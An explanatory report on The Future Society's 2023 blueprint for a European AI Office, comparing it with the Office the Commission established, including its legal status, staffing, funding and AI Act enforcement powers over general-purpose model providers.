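# The Future Society's Blueprint for the EU AI Office

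## Why did people want a central EU office for AI in 2023?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that implements the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, at EU level. It also supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The best-known examples are the models that run ChatGPT. The Commission set up the Office in 2024, and the Office's enforcement powers over those companies began on 2 August 2026. In autumn 2023, while the law was still under negotiation, a nonprofit named The Future Society published a blueprint for such an office. Several other organisations had their own designs.

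### The AI Act and its first draft

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depend on how much harm a use of AI could do. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. For high-risk uses, it set requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Most of these fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the European Parliament's official summary of the draft, gives exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery and the checking of travel documents as examples of high-risk use. Chatbots would be subject to light transparency duties, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, and most other AI systems, such as spam filters, would be subject to none.

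The Commission can propose an EU law of this kind, but the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must both approve it. Each first settles its own version, and then negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues. They reached one for the AI Act in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

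The AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in 2021, would apply across the EU but leave enforcement to each country. Every member state would name market surveillance authorities, the type of national regulator that already checks whether machinery and other products are safe. According to Brookings' *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, member states would also approve independent reviewers, either companies or nonprofits, to certify high-risk systems. The only EU-level body would be a European AI Board, which would advise the Commission and help the national authorities cooperate.

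This made sense for the technology that the drafters had in mind. Like a machine or a medical device, an exam-scoring system has a stated purpose and an identifiable maker, and a local inspector can examine it. The European Parliament noted that countries could build on their existing market surveillance if they found enough technical expertise, staff and money. By 2023 it seemed doubtful that they would. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London and Brussels, quoted a judgement from Brookings that only Spain, of the five most populous EU countries, seemed well prepared. The institute also recalled that national enforcement of the EU's data protection law had at times led to uneven protection.

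### From a board to an office

Members of the European Parliament had wanted more than a board for years. In a 2017 resolution on robotics and a 2019 report on industrial policy, the Parliament called for a European AI agency that would supply technical, legal and ethical expertise. Charlotte Stix, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, cited both in *Foundations for the future* (2021). Stix thought such an agency likely within ten years and described what it might do. It could coordinate national authorities, which is roughly the job the Commission had given the Board. It could gather data on the technology and forecast its development, or draft policy, for instance by proposing new categories of high-risk system. Or it could investigate whether companies obey the law, which would depend heavily on whether it had a legal right to see internal documents or had to rely on public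 information and goodwill. Stix also warned that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so the first design limits what governments can do later.

In *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues proposed terms of reference for an agency after holding a focus group and consulting experts. They then compared their proposal with the Commission's Board.

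The idea entered the negotiation in November 2022, when Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two rapporteurs who steered the law through Parliament, proposed replacing the Board with an AI Office. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the Office would have been close to a full EU agency, with legal personality and its own budget and employees. It would have been independent but accountable to the Parliament and the Council. Legal personality, which EU agencies have and Commission departments lack, lets a body act in law in its own name.

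Most of this Office's work would have been support: advising and training national authorities, giving opinions on technical standards, publishing an annual report, and holding consultations twice a year. Its one binding power would have been to settle serious disputes between national authorities over which of them was competent to enforce the law in a case, and it would have had to do so within three months. Some conservative members had previously resisted an AI agency because of the cost.

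The Council's December 2022 position kept the Board and gave it a standing subgroup for industry and civil society. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) welcomed the subgroup but thought it insufficient and wanted an independent body. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

### What general-purpose models changed

The rapporteurs' plan, as PYMNTS reported it, was mainly about cross-border cases and disputes between national authorities. General-purpose models gave people a different reason to want an office. ChatGPT came out at the end of the same month, November 2022, and by July 2023 Brakel and Uuk cited it as the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

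In the 2023 debate, people often called these models "foundation models" because other products are built on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute explained that they fit badly into a law modelled on product safety because they aren't released for one specific use or market, and an error in the model can spread quickly to the applications built on it. If a medical-records firm in Portugal and a recruitment firm in Poland both used the same American model, and that model had picked up a bias from its training data, both products might inherit the bias. Two national authorities would then open separate cases against companies that could neither inspect the training data nor retrain the model.

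Brakel and Uuk argued that a law placing all the duties on downstream firms requires them to do things they technically cannot, because they did not make the original data and design choices. Such firms may not control when their products change either. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that products built around one version of an OpenAI model could suddenly break when OpenAI adjusted it.

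Few companies were developing the most advanced models. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) counted about 10 providers of cutting-edge general-purpose models and about 14 of less general ones, with six companies on both lists. By comparison, there were more than 400 providers of generative AI systems. Guillem Bas's *RCG Position Paper* (2023) classified models by the amount of computation used to train them. Only seven models exceeded its suggested threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Such counts date quickly, and both sources expected to update their thresholds. In 2023, though, an enforcer would have had only a few leading developers to oversee, nearly all with headquarters in the United States or China.

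Without a single EU supervisor, 27 countries would each have to hire people able to examine the same few AI models, and each would bargain separately with companies that know far more about those models than any regulator does. A single team could build up the expertise once. This argument supports central supervision of models, but it gives no reason for Brussels to inspect an exam-scoring system in Finnish schools, where a national regulator knows the setting better.

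Parliament's June 2023 version of the law gave the Office tasks of both kinds. Bas quoted the provisions on models, under which the Office would monitor foundation models, talk regularly with their developers about compliance, report each year on the state of the field and issue guidelines on what counts as a large training run. The Office would also coordinate joint investigations into suspected widespread infringements, and Parliament wanted either the Office or national authorities to carry out unannounced inspections.

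### Rival designs for the Office

The Future Society describes itself in its *Press Room* as an independent nonprofit based in Europe and the United States. Its stated mission is to "align AI through better governance". Its executive director, the economist Nick Moës, worked on the AI Act's drafting and enforcement mechanisms, according to a biography published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Earlier in 2023, Moës and two colleagues argued for a central regulator in *Giving Agency to the AI Act*. Bas relied on that paper, and the Ada Lovelace Institute cited both it and the forthcoming blueprint for the AI Office.

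People disagreed mostly about the Office's legal form, its funding and the extent of its powers over companies. Bas was the most explicit about legal form. Writing for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), a science-policy organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, Bas asked for an independent body with its own legal personality and dismissed the AI Board as "a mere coordination mechanism". On this view, a well-resourced agency could be the main contact for people inside the EU and a credible counterpart to foreign governments and large developers.

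Brakel and Uuk also wanted a new agency, and feared that without one the Act would become a "paper tiger". They were partly responding to a weakness in Parliament's text, which let providers decide for themselves whether a system posed a significant risk, and release it while they waited for the regulator's answer. They therefore saw a need for a regulator strong enough to overrule providers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute focused more on funding than on legal form. It wanted funding at least equal to that of regulators in fields such as civil aviation and nuclear power. For scale, it cited Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and Office for Nuclear Regulation, which had around £90 million and 700 staff. An EU body for AI would cover a far larger market and could expect much larger figures. To pay for it, the institute proposed a mandatory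 fee on developers above a certain size, and noted that the European Medicines Agency gets 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates.

A fee would address the cost objections raised by members of Parliament, but it would also tie the Office's income to the companies it supervises, when other observers were already worried about industry influence. In an open letter to the future Office that the Carnegie Endowment published in autumn 2023, Hadrien Pouget and Johann Laux pointed to the expert group that had advised the Commission before the Act. Many of its 52 members represented industry, and under their influence the group dropped the phrase "red lines", for uses of AI to ban, from its final document. Pouget and Laux expected the Office to have limited power to make decisions and to exert influence through advice on technical standards, amendments and court cases, but they warned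 that even an advisory body is a tempting target for capture.

On access to companies, the civil society proposals overlapped a good deal:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers to notify the Office or national regulators when they began a large training run, and to disclose the computing power involved and the results of capability tests.
- Brakel and Uuk wanted developers to report release plans for systems still in development, and wanted the Office to give vetted outside researchers access to advanced models.
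- Bas wanted the Office to set the thresholds that define the most advanced models, act as a hub for independent testing and assess large-scale risks itself.

All of these would let officials learn about a model before it reached the public. Ordinary market surveillance does not do this well because it focuses on products already on sale.

Industry views differed. In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), DIGITALEUROPE, a large trade association for digital companies, accepted a "centralised approach" through either the Board or the Office, and valued coordination as a way to prevent inconsistent application. It also wanted existing authorities to keep their enforcement role, and it asked for EU-wide safeguards against disproportionate decisions, a 48-month transition and light-touch rules for general-purpose AI. These positions are consistent from a company's point of view, because central coordination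 protects it from 27 national interpretations of the same law, while a central investigator adds a new risk.

DIGITAL SME, an alliance of small and medium-sized digital companies, backed an EU agency outright in *The case for an EU AI Agency*, despite budget concerns. It feared that the costs of the AI Act would leave Europe wholly dependent on AI made elsewhere, and it hoped an agency would help small firms understand the rules and find funding. That job is much broader than enforcement and would have competed with it for staff.

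### The Spanish compromise and the December agreement

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so Spanish officials had to find a text that both governments and Parliament could accept. They dealt with the rules first, and on 17 October they shared a paper of possible compromises for the 24 October trilogue, Euractiv reported. The paper proposed transparency requirements for all foundation models and additional ones for "very capable" models, according to *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum and three AI companies. After the trilogue, a deal on tiered rules seemed close, and Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on every foundation model, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

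On 7 November 2023, the EU Council's Spanish presidency proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain obligations on foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Commission could act on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could require a provider to give it access to the model. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that the Commission could delegate audits to independent auditors or to vetted "red teams", experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses. An AI Office and a scientific panel would advise on the most capable models and monitor safety concerns. Providers that broke the rules would face penalties, which the presidency had not yet set.

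Late in 2023, the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU told the other governments in a note that national market surveillance would continue to apply to AI systems, while general-purpose models would come under a "new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement" through the AI Office. Spain had centralised the supervision of models, where the case for centralising was strongest, and left the rest of the 2021 structure largely unchanged. But the powers would go to the Commission, which is responsible for Europe's industrial policy as well as its laws, rather than to the independent agency that Bas, Brakel and Uuk had asked for.

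The plan then ran into a more basic dispute over whether there should be binding rules on models at all. France, Germany and Italy had agreed on a line of "mandatory self-regulation", according to Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December ‘trilogue’*, and leading members of Parliament answered with a counter-proposal. If the three governments had prevailed, a central office would have had few binding rules on models to enforce. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*, they still did not support the Spanish approach when the member states' ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December, ahead of a possibly final trilogue on 6 December.

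Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, according to the European Commission's decision founding the Office. The agreement kept binding rules for general-purpose models. All providers would have transparency duties, and those whose models posed systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, would also have to test and secure them. In *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), The Future Society urged governments and Parliament to approve the text, and praised its AI Office within the Commission, its panel of independent experts and its coordinating Board. The deal did not include the separate body with its own legal personality that the rapporteurs had proposed thirteen months earlier.

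## What did The Future Society propose?

The Future Society's website lists the proposal as "a blueprint for the European AI Office", with cover images from October 2023. It is separate from *Giving Agency to the AI Act*, which came out in spring 2023, and the site lists no revised edition. This account relies on an interview with Nicolas Moës, who worked on the blueprint, and on the organisation's statements, because the blueprint's text was not available.

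Moës was then the organisation's director for European AI governance. The Innovator, a business-technology publication, interviewed him for its *Interview Of The Week* in early November 2023, the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit.

### The case for outside scrutiny

Moës thought AI companies were inconsistent because they warned publicly of serious risks and welcomed oversight, but refused to let outsiders examine their work. The companies argued that governments lacked the expertise, so each company should assess its own safety in private. Moës compared this to "asking students to grade their own homework". He saw the summit as another example of this, because it ended in commitments that companies would set and assess themselves.

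Moës wanted third parties who could understand the models, question the evidence and stop some of the more reckless developments. He liked the idea of an AI Office partly because it would come with a pool of independent researchers to check compliance. This answers the companies' point about expertise, since a government without people who can examine a model can bring them in. But the researchers would also need a legal right to see the model, and he did not describe one.

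In October, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed an international panel on AI safety modelled on the UN's climate panel. Moës called the idea too weak and likened it to studying a fire while the room burns. He wanted action while the risks were being studied, because AI systems were already spreading misinformation and weakening privacy.

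He also argued that without rules for the few suppliers of the most capable models, established European companies would bear liability for harm by default. The suppliers wanted responsibility to fall on the firms that used their models. He added that the suppliers' freedom to update a model at will violated many European companies' procurement rules.

He wanted the rules to be "simple but concrete" standards for safety, risk mitigation, reliability and quality. He complained that leading developers refused even basic quality management, checks on their customers' identities, and policies to prevent major accidents.

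### Staff, money and legal status

Moës saw recruitment as an open problem. One option under discussion was to draw on experts from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which the EU had created to support the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Moës described these experts as vetted, independent and skilled enough to probe models for dangers.

Independent academics might be harder to find. According to Moës, Big Tech funded 58% of the faculty working on AI's social impact. He cited the figure to explain why researchers who worried about different harms spent so much time attacking each other, but it is also a reason to think the Office would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

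He said only that the funding model would be very important and would "need to be independent". He did not give an amount or say whether he meant independent of the companies, the Commission's budget or both.

He also left the Office's legal form open, saying that one of the key questions was whether it had to be a legal entity independent from other Commission teams.

In its January 2024 statement backing the AI Act, The Future Society expected the Office to adapt policies as the technology advanced, and the expert panel to develop methods for evaluating the most powerful systems. It did not ask for the Office to have separate legal status, but this omission is weak evidence of what it would have preferred, because the Act still needed final approval and The Future Society warned that rejecting it would leave people unprotected for at least two more years.

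### How a case might run

Suppose a general-purpose model has a flaw that lets users extract instructions for a cyberattack, and companies in France, Poland and Portugal have built the model into their products. Moës did not say who would notice the flaw first, but it could be a national authority that receives a complaint or experts already testing the model.

The Office would probably lead the investigation, based on a division of labour in the Spanish presidency's October proposal, not in the blueprint. As Moës summarised that proposal, the Office would handle international issues around foundation models and big cases involving several countries, and would join local cases only when national authorities disagreed or needed advice. Independent researchers, perhaps from ECAT, could then test the model and check the provider's safety claims.

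Moës wanted outside scrutiny to be able to stop dangerous developments, which implies some power to intervene. He did not say whether the Office could respond to the findings by ordering a repair, taking the model off the market or fining the provider.

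## How do the Office's legal status, staff and money compare with the proposal?

### A part of the Commission

In late 2023, Moës considered it a key question whether the Office had to be a legal entity separate from other Commission teams. Less than seven weeks after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) settled the question by making the Office part of DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. The Office therefore has no legal personality, so a company that wants to challenge its work in court has to sue the Commission.

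The Office is closely tied to DG CNECT. It comes under the department's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal processes. Its staff help prepare decisions in investigations, but the Commission makes them. Despite its name, the Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, according to a footnote to the founding decision.

An earlier draft of the decision, which Euractiv obtained, left more room for the Office to be autonomous. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* reports that officials were still discussing whether the Office should have its own political objectives or work as an extension of the unit already responsible for the AI Act. The final decision gives the Office a long list of tasks but places it under the department's plan, which is much closer to the second option.

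CAIDP Europe, a civil society organisation, came to a similar view in *EU AI Office* (2024), which compared the new structure with the old one and called the Office a "slight adaptation" of the Commission's Directorate on AI and Digital Industry. The reorganisation took effect on 16 June 2024. CAIDP Europe welcomed the quick start but regretted the secrecy around it, and noted that the Commission had yet to clarify what its justice department, which handles fundamental rights, would contribute.

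The Office is far from the near-agency that the Parliament's rapporteurs wanted in 2022. How far it is from The Future Society's position is less clear, because Moës left legal separation open and The Future Society praised the in-house Office six days after the founding decision.

### Units and tasks

The Commission presented the Office's structure on 29 May 2024, with Lucilla Sioli as its head, according to Euronews. It had five units, whose work EUbusiness and Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* described:

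- Regulation and Compliance works for uniform application of the AI Act across the EU, and contributes to investigations and sanctions.
- AI Safety identifies systemic risks from very capable general-purpose models, looks for ways to reduce them and develops approaches to testing.
- Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development. It also coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to develop uses of generative AI in industry and the public sector.
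- AI for Societal Good supports projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination coordinates the EU's policies on AI innovation.

The Office has since gained a sixth unit, AI in Health and Life Science, according to the European Commission's web page *European AI Office*, updated in or after May 2026. The Office also has two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs.

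Only two of the Office's six units, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", deal mainly with the AI Act's rules. The other four fund, promote or coordinate the use of AI. This follows from the founding decision, which requires the Office both to help enforce the AI Act and to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, partly to help European competitiveness. Moës, by contrast, had valued the Office because it would let independent people check whether companies complied.

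### Staff

On 30 January 2024, the European Commission told national officials that the Office would need the equivalent of 100 full-time staff, according to its meeting slides, *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024). By May, the planned number had grown to 140, the figure given by Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, in the announcement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* also reported the increase. In 2026, the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants.

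The Office has more staff than first estimated but probably fewer than planned in May 2024, even though it has since gained a unit. It is also far smaller than the British nuclear and aviation regulators that the Ada Lovelace Institute had used as comparisons, although it covers 27 countries. Many of its staff don't work on enforcement.

The Commission doesn't publish how many people work in the AI Safety unit. An even split of 125 people across six units would give each about 20, but the units may differ a lot in size. The unit's size matters because it has to judge whether a model poses a systemic risk, which Moës thought companies shouldn't be left to do themselves.

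The Office was slow to fill its senior technical posts. More than 100 days into its setup, it had neither a head of the AI Safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, as Petropoulos and Reddel pointed out in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They wrote the piece for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, in the second half of 2024. They argued that the adviser would influence whom the Office hired and that good researchers would be reluctant to join without a respected scientist in charge.

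The Office was still advertising the adviser's post on 19 November 2024, with applications due by 13 December, almost eleven months after the founding decision, according to EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website that tracks the law. In January 2024, the Commission had expected the rules on general-purpose models to apply from about May 2025, and had listed codes of practice, which spell out how providers can comply, among the Office's first tasks. The Office therefore had no chief scientist for much of the time it had to prepare.

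Petropoulos and Reddel contrasted this with Britain and the United States. Less than three months after its founding, the UK AI Safety Institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. Over a similar period, the US institute had recruited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. The comparison is a little unfair, because those institutes studied and tested models but did not have to enforce a law. Still, the Office needs the same kind of experts to test models, and it will have to compete for them with companies that, by Petropoulos and Reddel's estimate, could pay a suitable adviser a six- or seven-figure salary.

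A separate agency would not necessarily have hired faster. The British and American institutes were also part of government departments, so being in-house doesn't by itself keep experts away. EU agencies generally hire under the same staff regulations as the Commission, and would also have had trouble matching the companies' pay. An agency might still have searched more widely. Petropoulos and Reddel worried that the Commission would choose an internal candidate as adviser, and mentioned suspicions that its internal rules excluded external candidates. The public advertisement in November let outsiders learn about the job, but it came late.

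The founding decision adopted part of Moës's idea of drawing on experts from ECAT, the EU's centre for algorithmic transparency. Under the decision, the Office is to work with ECAT on evaluating and testing general-purpose models, but ECAT's experts don't move into the Office. The Office also provides administrative support to the scientific panel. These arrangements are close to the pool of researchers Moës wanted, although the experts must divide their time between the Office and their other work.

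### Money

Moës said that the Office's funding would "need to be independent" but didn't say of whom. The Office is financially independent of the companies it supervises, at least in its founding arrangements, because its money comes from the EU budget. It isn't independent of the Commission in this way.

Under the European Commission's founding decision, the Office's officials are DG CNECT staff who already did related work or whom the department redeploys, "in the light of budgetary constraints". The administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for digital technology, pays for other staff. The programme's AI funds cover operating costs.

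According to the slides of 30 January 2024, the Office would also get a new budget line within the Digital Europe programme, after a joint statement by Parliament and the Council. A separate line makes it easier for Parliament and governments to see what the Office costs and to object if the amount falls, but it doesn't create a separate source of income. The founding decision counts Digital Europe among the programmes that foster the uptake of AI, so the same programme pays for testing models and for getting companies to use AI. If its budget stays the same, spending more on either can leave less money for the other.

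The Office also buys expertise. It prepared a €9,080,000 tender for contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender has six lots, so the Office can hire different specialists for different parts of the work. This helps with slow recruitment, since a contractor can bring a team that already knows how to test models. But it also makes the Office partly dependent on outsiders, who may have worked for the companies whose models they test, or may hope to. Moës raised a similar problem when he complained about Big Tech's funding of academics. If the contractors keep most of the know-how, the Office will also have to pay for it again when the contracts end.

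Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines pay the Commission an annual fee that covers the cost of supervising them. The decision that set up the AI Office includes no such fee for AI companies, though the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed one in 2023.

A fee would let the Office grow with the industry it supervises and draw less from a programme meant for investment. The main drawback is that the Office would depend on the companies for money, but less so if the law fixes the fee, because a company then can't threaten to withhold payment when it dislikes a decision. A fee would meet Moës's demand for independence better than the present arrangement if he was worried about dependence on the Commission's budget, but worse if he was worried about dependence on the companies.

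### Should the Office have been independent?

The best argument for an in-house office is speed. The founding decision took effect on 21 February 2024, more than five months before the AI Act entered into force, because the Commission wanted to begin preparing at once. The Commission could set up the Office without a vote in Parliament or the Council. A new agency would have needed both to agree on a legal basis, and then a director, staff and premises. The Office lost some of this head start because its search for a scientific adviser was slow, but a new agency might well have begun its own search later.

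An in-house office can also work more easily with the teams that enforce the EU's other digital laws. The Commission offered to house the Office because it expected such synergies, according to ERA Portal Austria (2024). For example, when a company puts its own general-purpose model into a very large search engine, the founding decision requires the Office to coordinate fully with the Commission's existing supervision of that search engine under the Digital Services Act. An outside agency would have had to negotiate access to the Commission's files. Being in-house doesn't guarantee coordination, though. In mid-2024, CAIDP Europe noted that the Commission had yet to explain how the Office would work with the structures for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of large platforms.

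The main argument against the arrangement is that the same Office promotes AI and polices it. Petropoulos and Reddel questioned whether it was wise to combine innovation, safety and regulation in one organisation when many of those aims conflict. A manager who has spent months persuading companies to invest in Europe may hesitate to open a case against one of them. The two roles may also compete for staff, for example when the Office has a vacancy and must choose between a safety tester and someone to run a funding programme.

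The Commission sees less of a conflict between promoting AI and addressing its risks, and its founding decision for the Office describes the two as a "twin objective" of EU policy. The two aims can support each other, because companies may be more willing to buy AI products that a credible regulator has checked, and officials who know the industry may write more practical rules. They are harder to reconcile when the Office has to decide whether to delay or restrict a product that European companies want to use.

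Outside groups also press the Office to give more weight to promotion. The Center for Data Innovation's *Two Key Moves the EU's New AI Office Should Make* (2024) urged it to lead a "pro-innovation outlook" on AI governance and argued that European competitiveness depended on this. An independent agency would face the same lobbying, but if its only legal task were enforcement, it could reply that competitiveness, which is part of the Office's mandate, was outside its own.

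The Office's tasks of regulating and promoting AI could be separated without creating a new regulator. Petropoulos and Reddel suggested that if the Commission couldn't recruit outside scientists, the Office might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. That would remove the Office's most obvious conflict of interest, but it would be only a partial remedy because the Office would still answer to a Commission department responsible for all digital policy.

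It is too early to tell whether political pressure affects the Office's choice of cases, because its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. But the Commission had already proposed changes to the AI Act itself in November 2025, in a package known as the AI omnibus, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. On the Office's web page, the Commission lists the omnibus among its initiatives to promote the development and adoption of AI, and describes its aim as keeping the rules clear, simple and "innovation-friendly". An independent agency couldn't have prevented the omnibus, because the Commission would still have had the right to propose changes to the law. But the agency's head could have told Parliament publicly if a change would make enforcement harder, which the head of a Commission office has much less freedom to do.

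## How do the Office's powers over general-purpose AI models compare with the proposal?

Moës did not specify what legal powers and penalties would back up the outside scrutiny he wanted. The AI Act sets out such powers in Articles 88 to 94 and fines in Article 101. These provisions are more detailed than anything in Moës's interview, but they leave the first assessment of a model to its provider and apply only to models on the EU market.

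### Who enforces the rules on models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. According to Recital 162 in the Act's preamble, this is meant to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. National market surveillance authorities still supervise most AI systems. A Portuguese regulator can therefore investigate a recruitment tool, but not the American general-purpose model it uses.

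The Future of Life Institute's guide to the enforcement rules lists the duties the Office must enforce. Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source providers have only the last two duties, unless their model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

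The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that lead to systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before the model is finished. This requirement is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 proposal that developers give notice when a large training run begins.

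### How a case starts

Take again the model with the cyberattack flaw, which companies in France, Poland and Portugal have built into their products. Moës left the start of such a case open, but under the Act it can begin in several ways:

- The Office can find the problem through its own monitoring, which includes checking whether providers follow a code of practice they have signed.
- Any of the three companies can complain to the Office. Such companies receive technical documentation from the provider, so they know the model better than an ordinary user does.
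- A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers, if the authority needs this to do its own job.
- The scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk at EU level, or about a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk.

Members of the public can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The Future of Life Institute thinks this right may cover breaches by model providers as well as by makers of AI systems, but nobody has tested that reading. If it is correct, a user's complaint could lead a national authority to ask the Commission to act.

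The scientific panel has at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The panel can't give providers orders, but the deadline makes it hard for officials to put off responding to an awkward warning. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Moës is now the panel's vice-chair, so he can help decide how it uses this power.

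### Documents and access to the model

Once the Office has a reason to look at the model, it can begin with Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs. The Commission can also request information on the panel's behalf. In the example, officials could ask what tests the provider ran for cyberattack risks and what the results were. The Commission can fine a provider just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

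Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to show whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can request access to the model through an API, the interface through which other software sends it requests, or by other technical means, including its source code. Testers with API access could try to reproduce the cyberattack flaw themselves. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this work, including members of the scientific panel.

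Before asking for access to a model, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" under the Act with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This may settle a simple problem quickly, but it also gives the provider time to make its case before anyone outside the company has examined the model.

Article 92 provides the legal right of access to models that Moës's independent researchers would have needed, but outside experts can use it only if the Commission appoints them. Moës objected to self-assessment by companies, yet under the Act the provider of a model with systemic risk still does its own evaluation. The Commission can check that evaluation but does not have to.

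### Orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider. These requests work much like orders, because a provider that refuses can be fined. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

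The provider can avoid an order on systemic risk by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can offer remedies without a formal finding that they broke the law. For the cyberattack flaw, the provider might promise to retrain the model by a fixed date and let an outside team test the result.

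A withdrawal order could stop a dangerous model, as Moës wanted, but only once the model is on sale. The Commission decides whether to issue the order, and the experts who test the model can only advise. In the example, the order would also deprive companies in three countries of a component their products depend on, so the Commission has good reason to try repairs and commitments first.

During this process, Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights that companies already have under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, the general law on product checks. The authority must let the company respond before it makes a decision, unless the matter is too urgent. It must also state the grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. These rights slow an investigation, but a decision that ignores them is easier to overturn in court. Moës did not discuss them.

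Article 101 allows fines on four grounds: breaking the Act's rules on models, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit only for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

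| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

The fixed amount could ruin a small developer, since it is three quarters of the annual turnover of the smallest company in the table. For the largest companies, the percentage matters more. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion. Other EU digital laws allow higher fines, up to 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the data protection law. For the company with €10 billion in turnover, those limits would be €600 million and €400 million.

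Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model. The Future of Life Institute's guide places all four grounds under the 3% limit, which matches the wording of Article 101. The difference matters because a provider with something to hide might weigh the penalty for refusing access against the consequences of being found out. A provider with €10 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €300 million for refusing under the 3% limit, but only €100 million under the 1% limit.

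The Act left the details of these proceedings for later. CMS, an international law firm, noted in 2024 that the exact procedure for fines did not yet exist. The Commission has since drafted a regulation on how it will run evaluations and fine proceedings. Uuk (2026) responded to the draft in April 2026 in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

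### Systems built on a provider's own model

Some companies build AI systems on their own models, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. According to CMS, the Act already made the Office the market surveillance authority for such systems, so that one regulator could examine both the model and the system.

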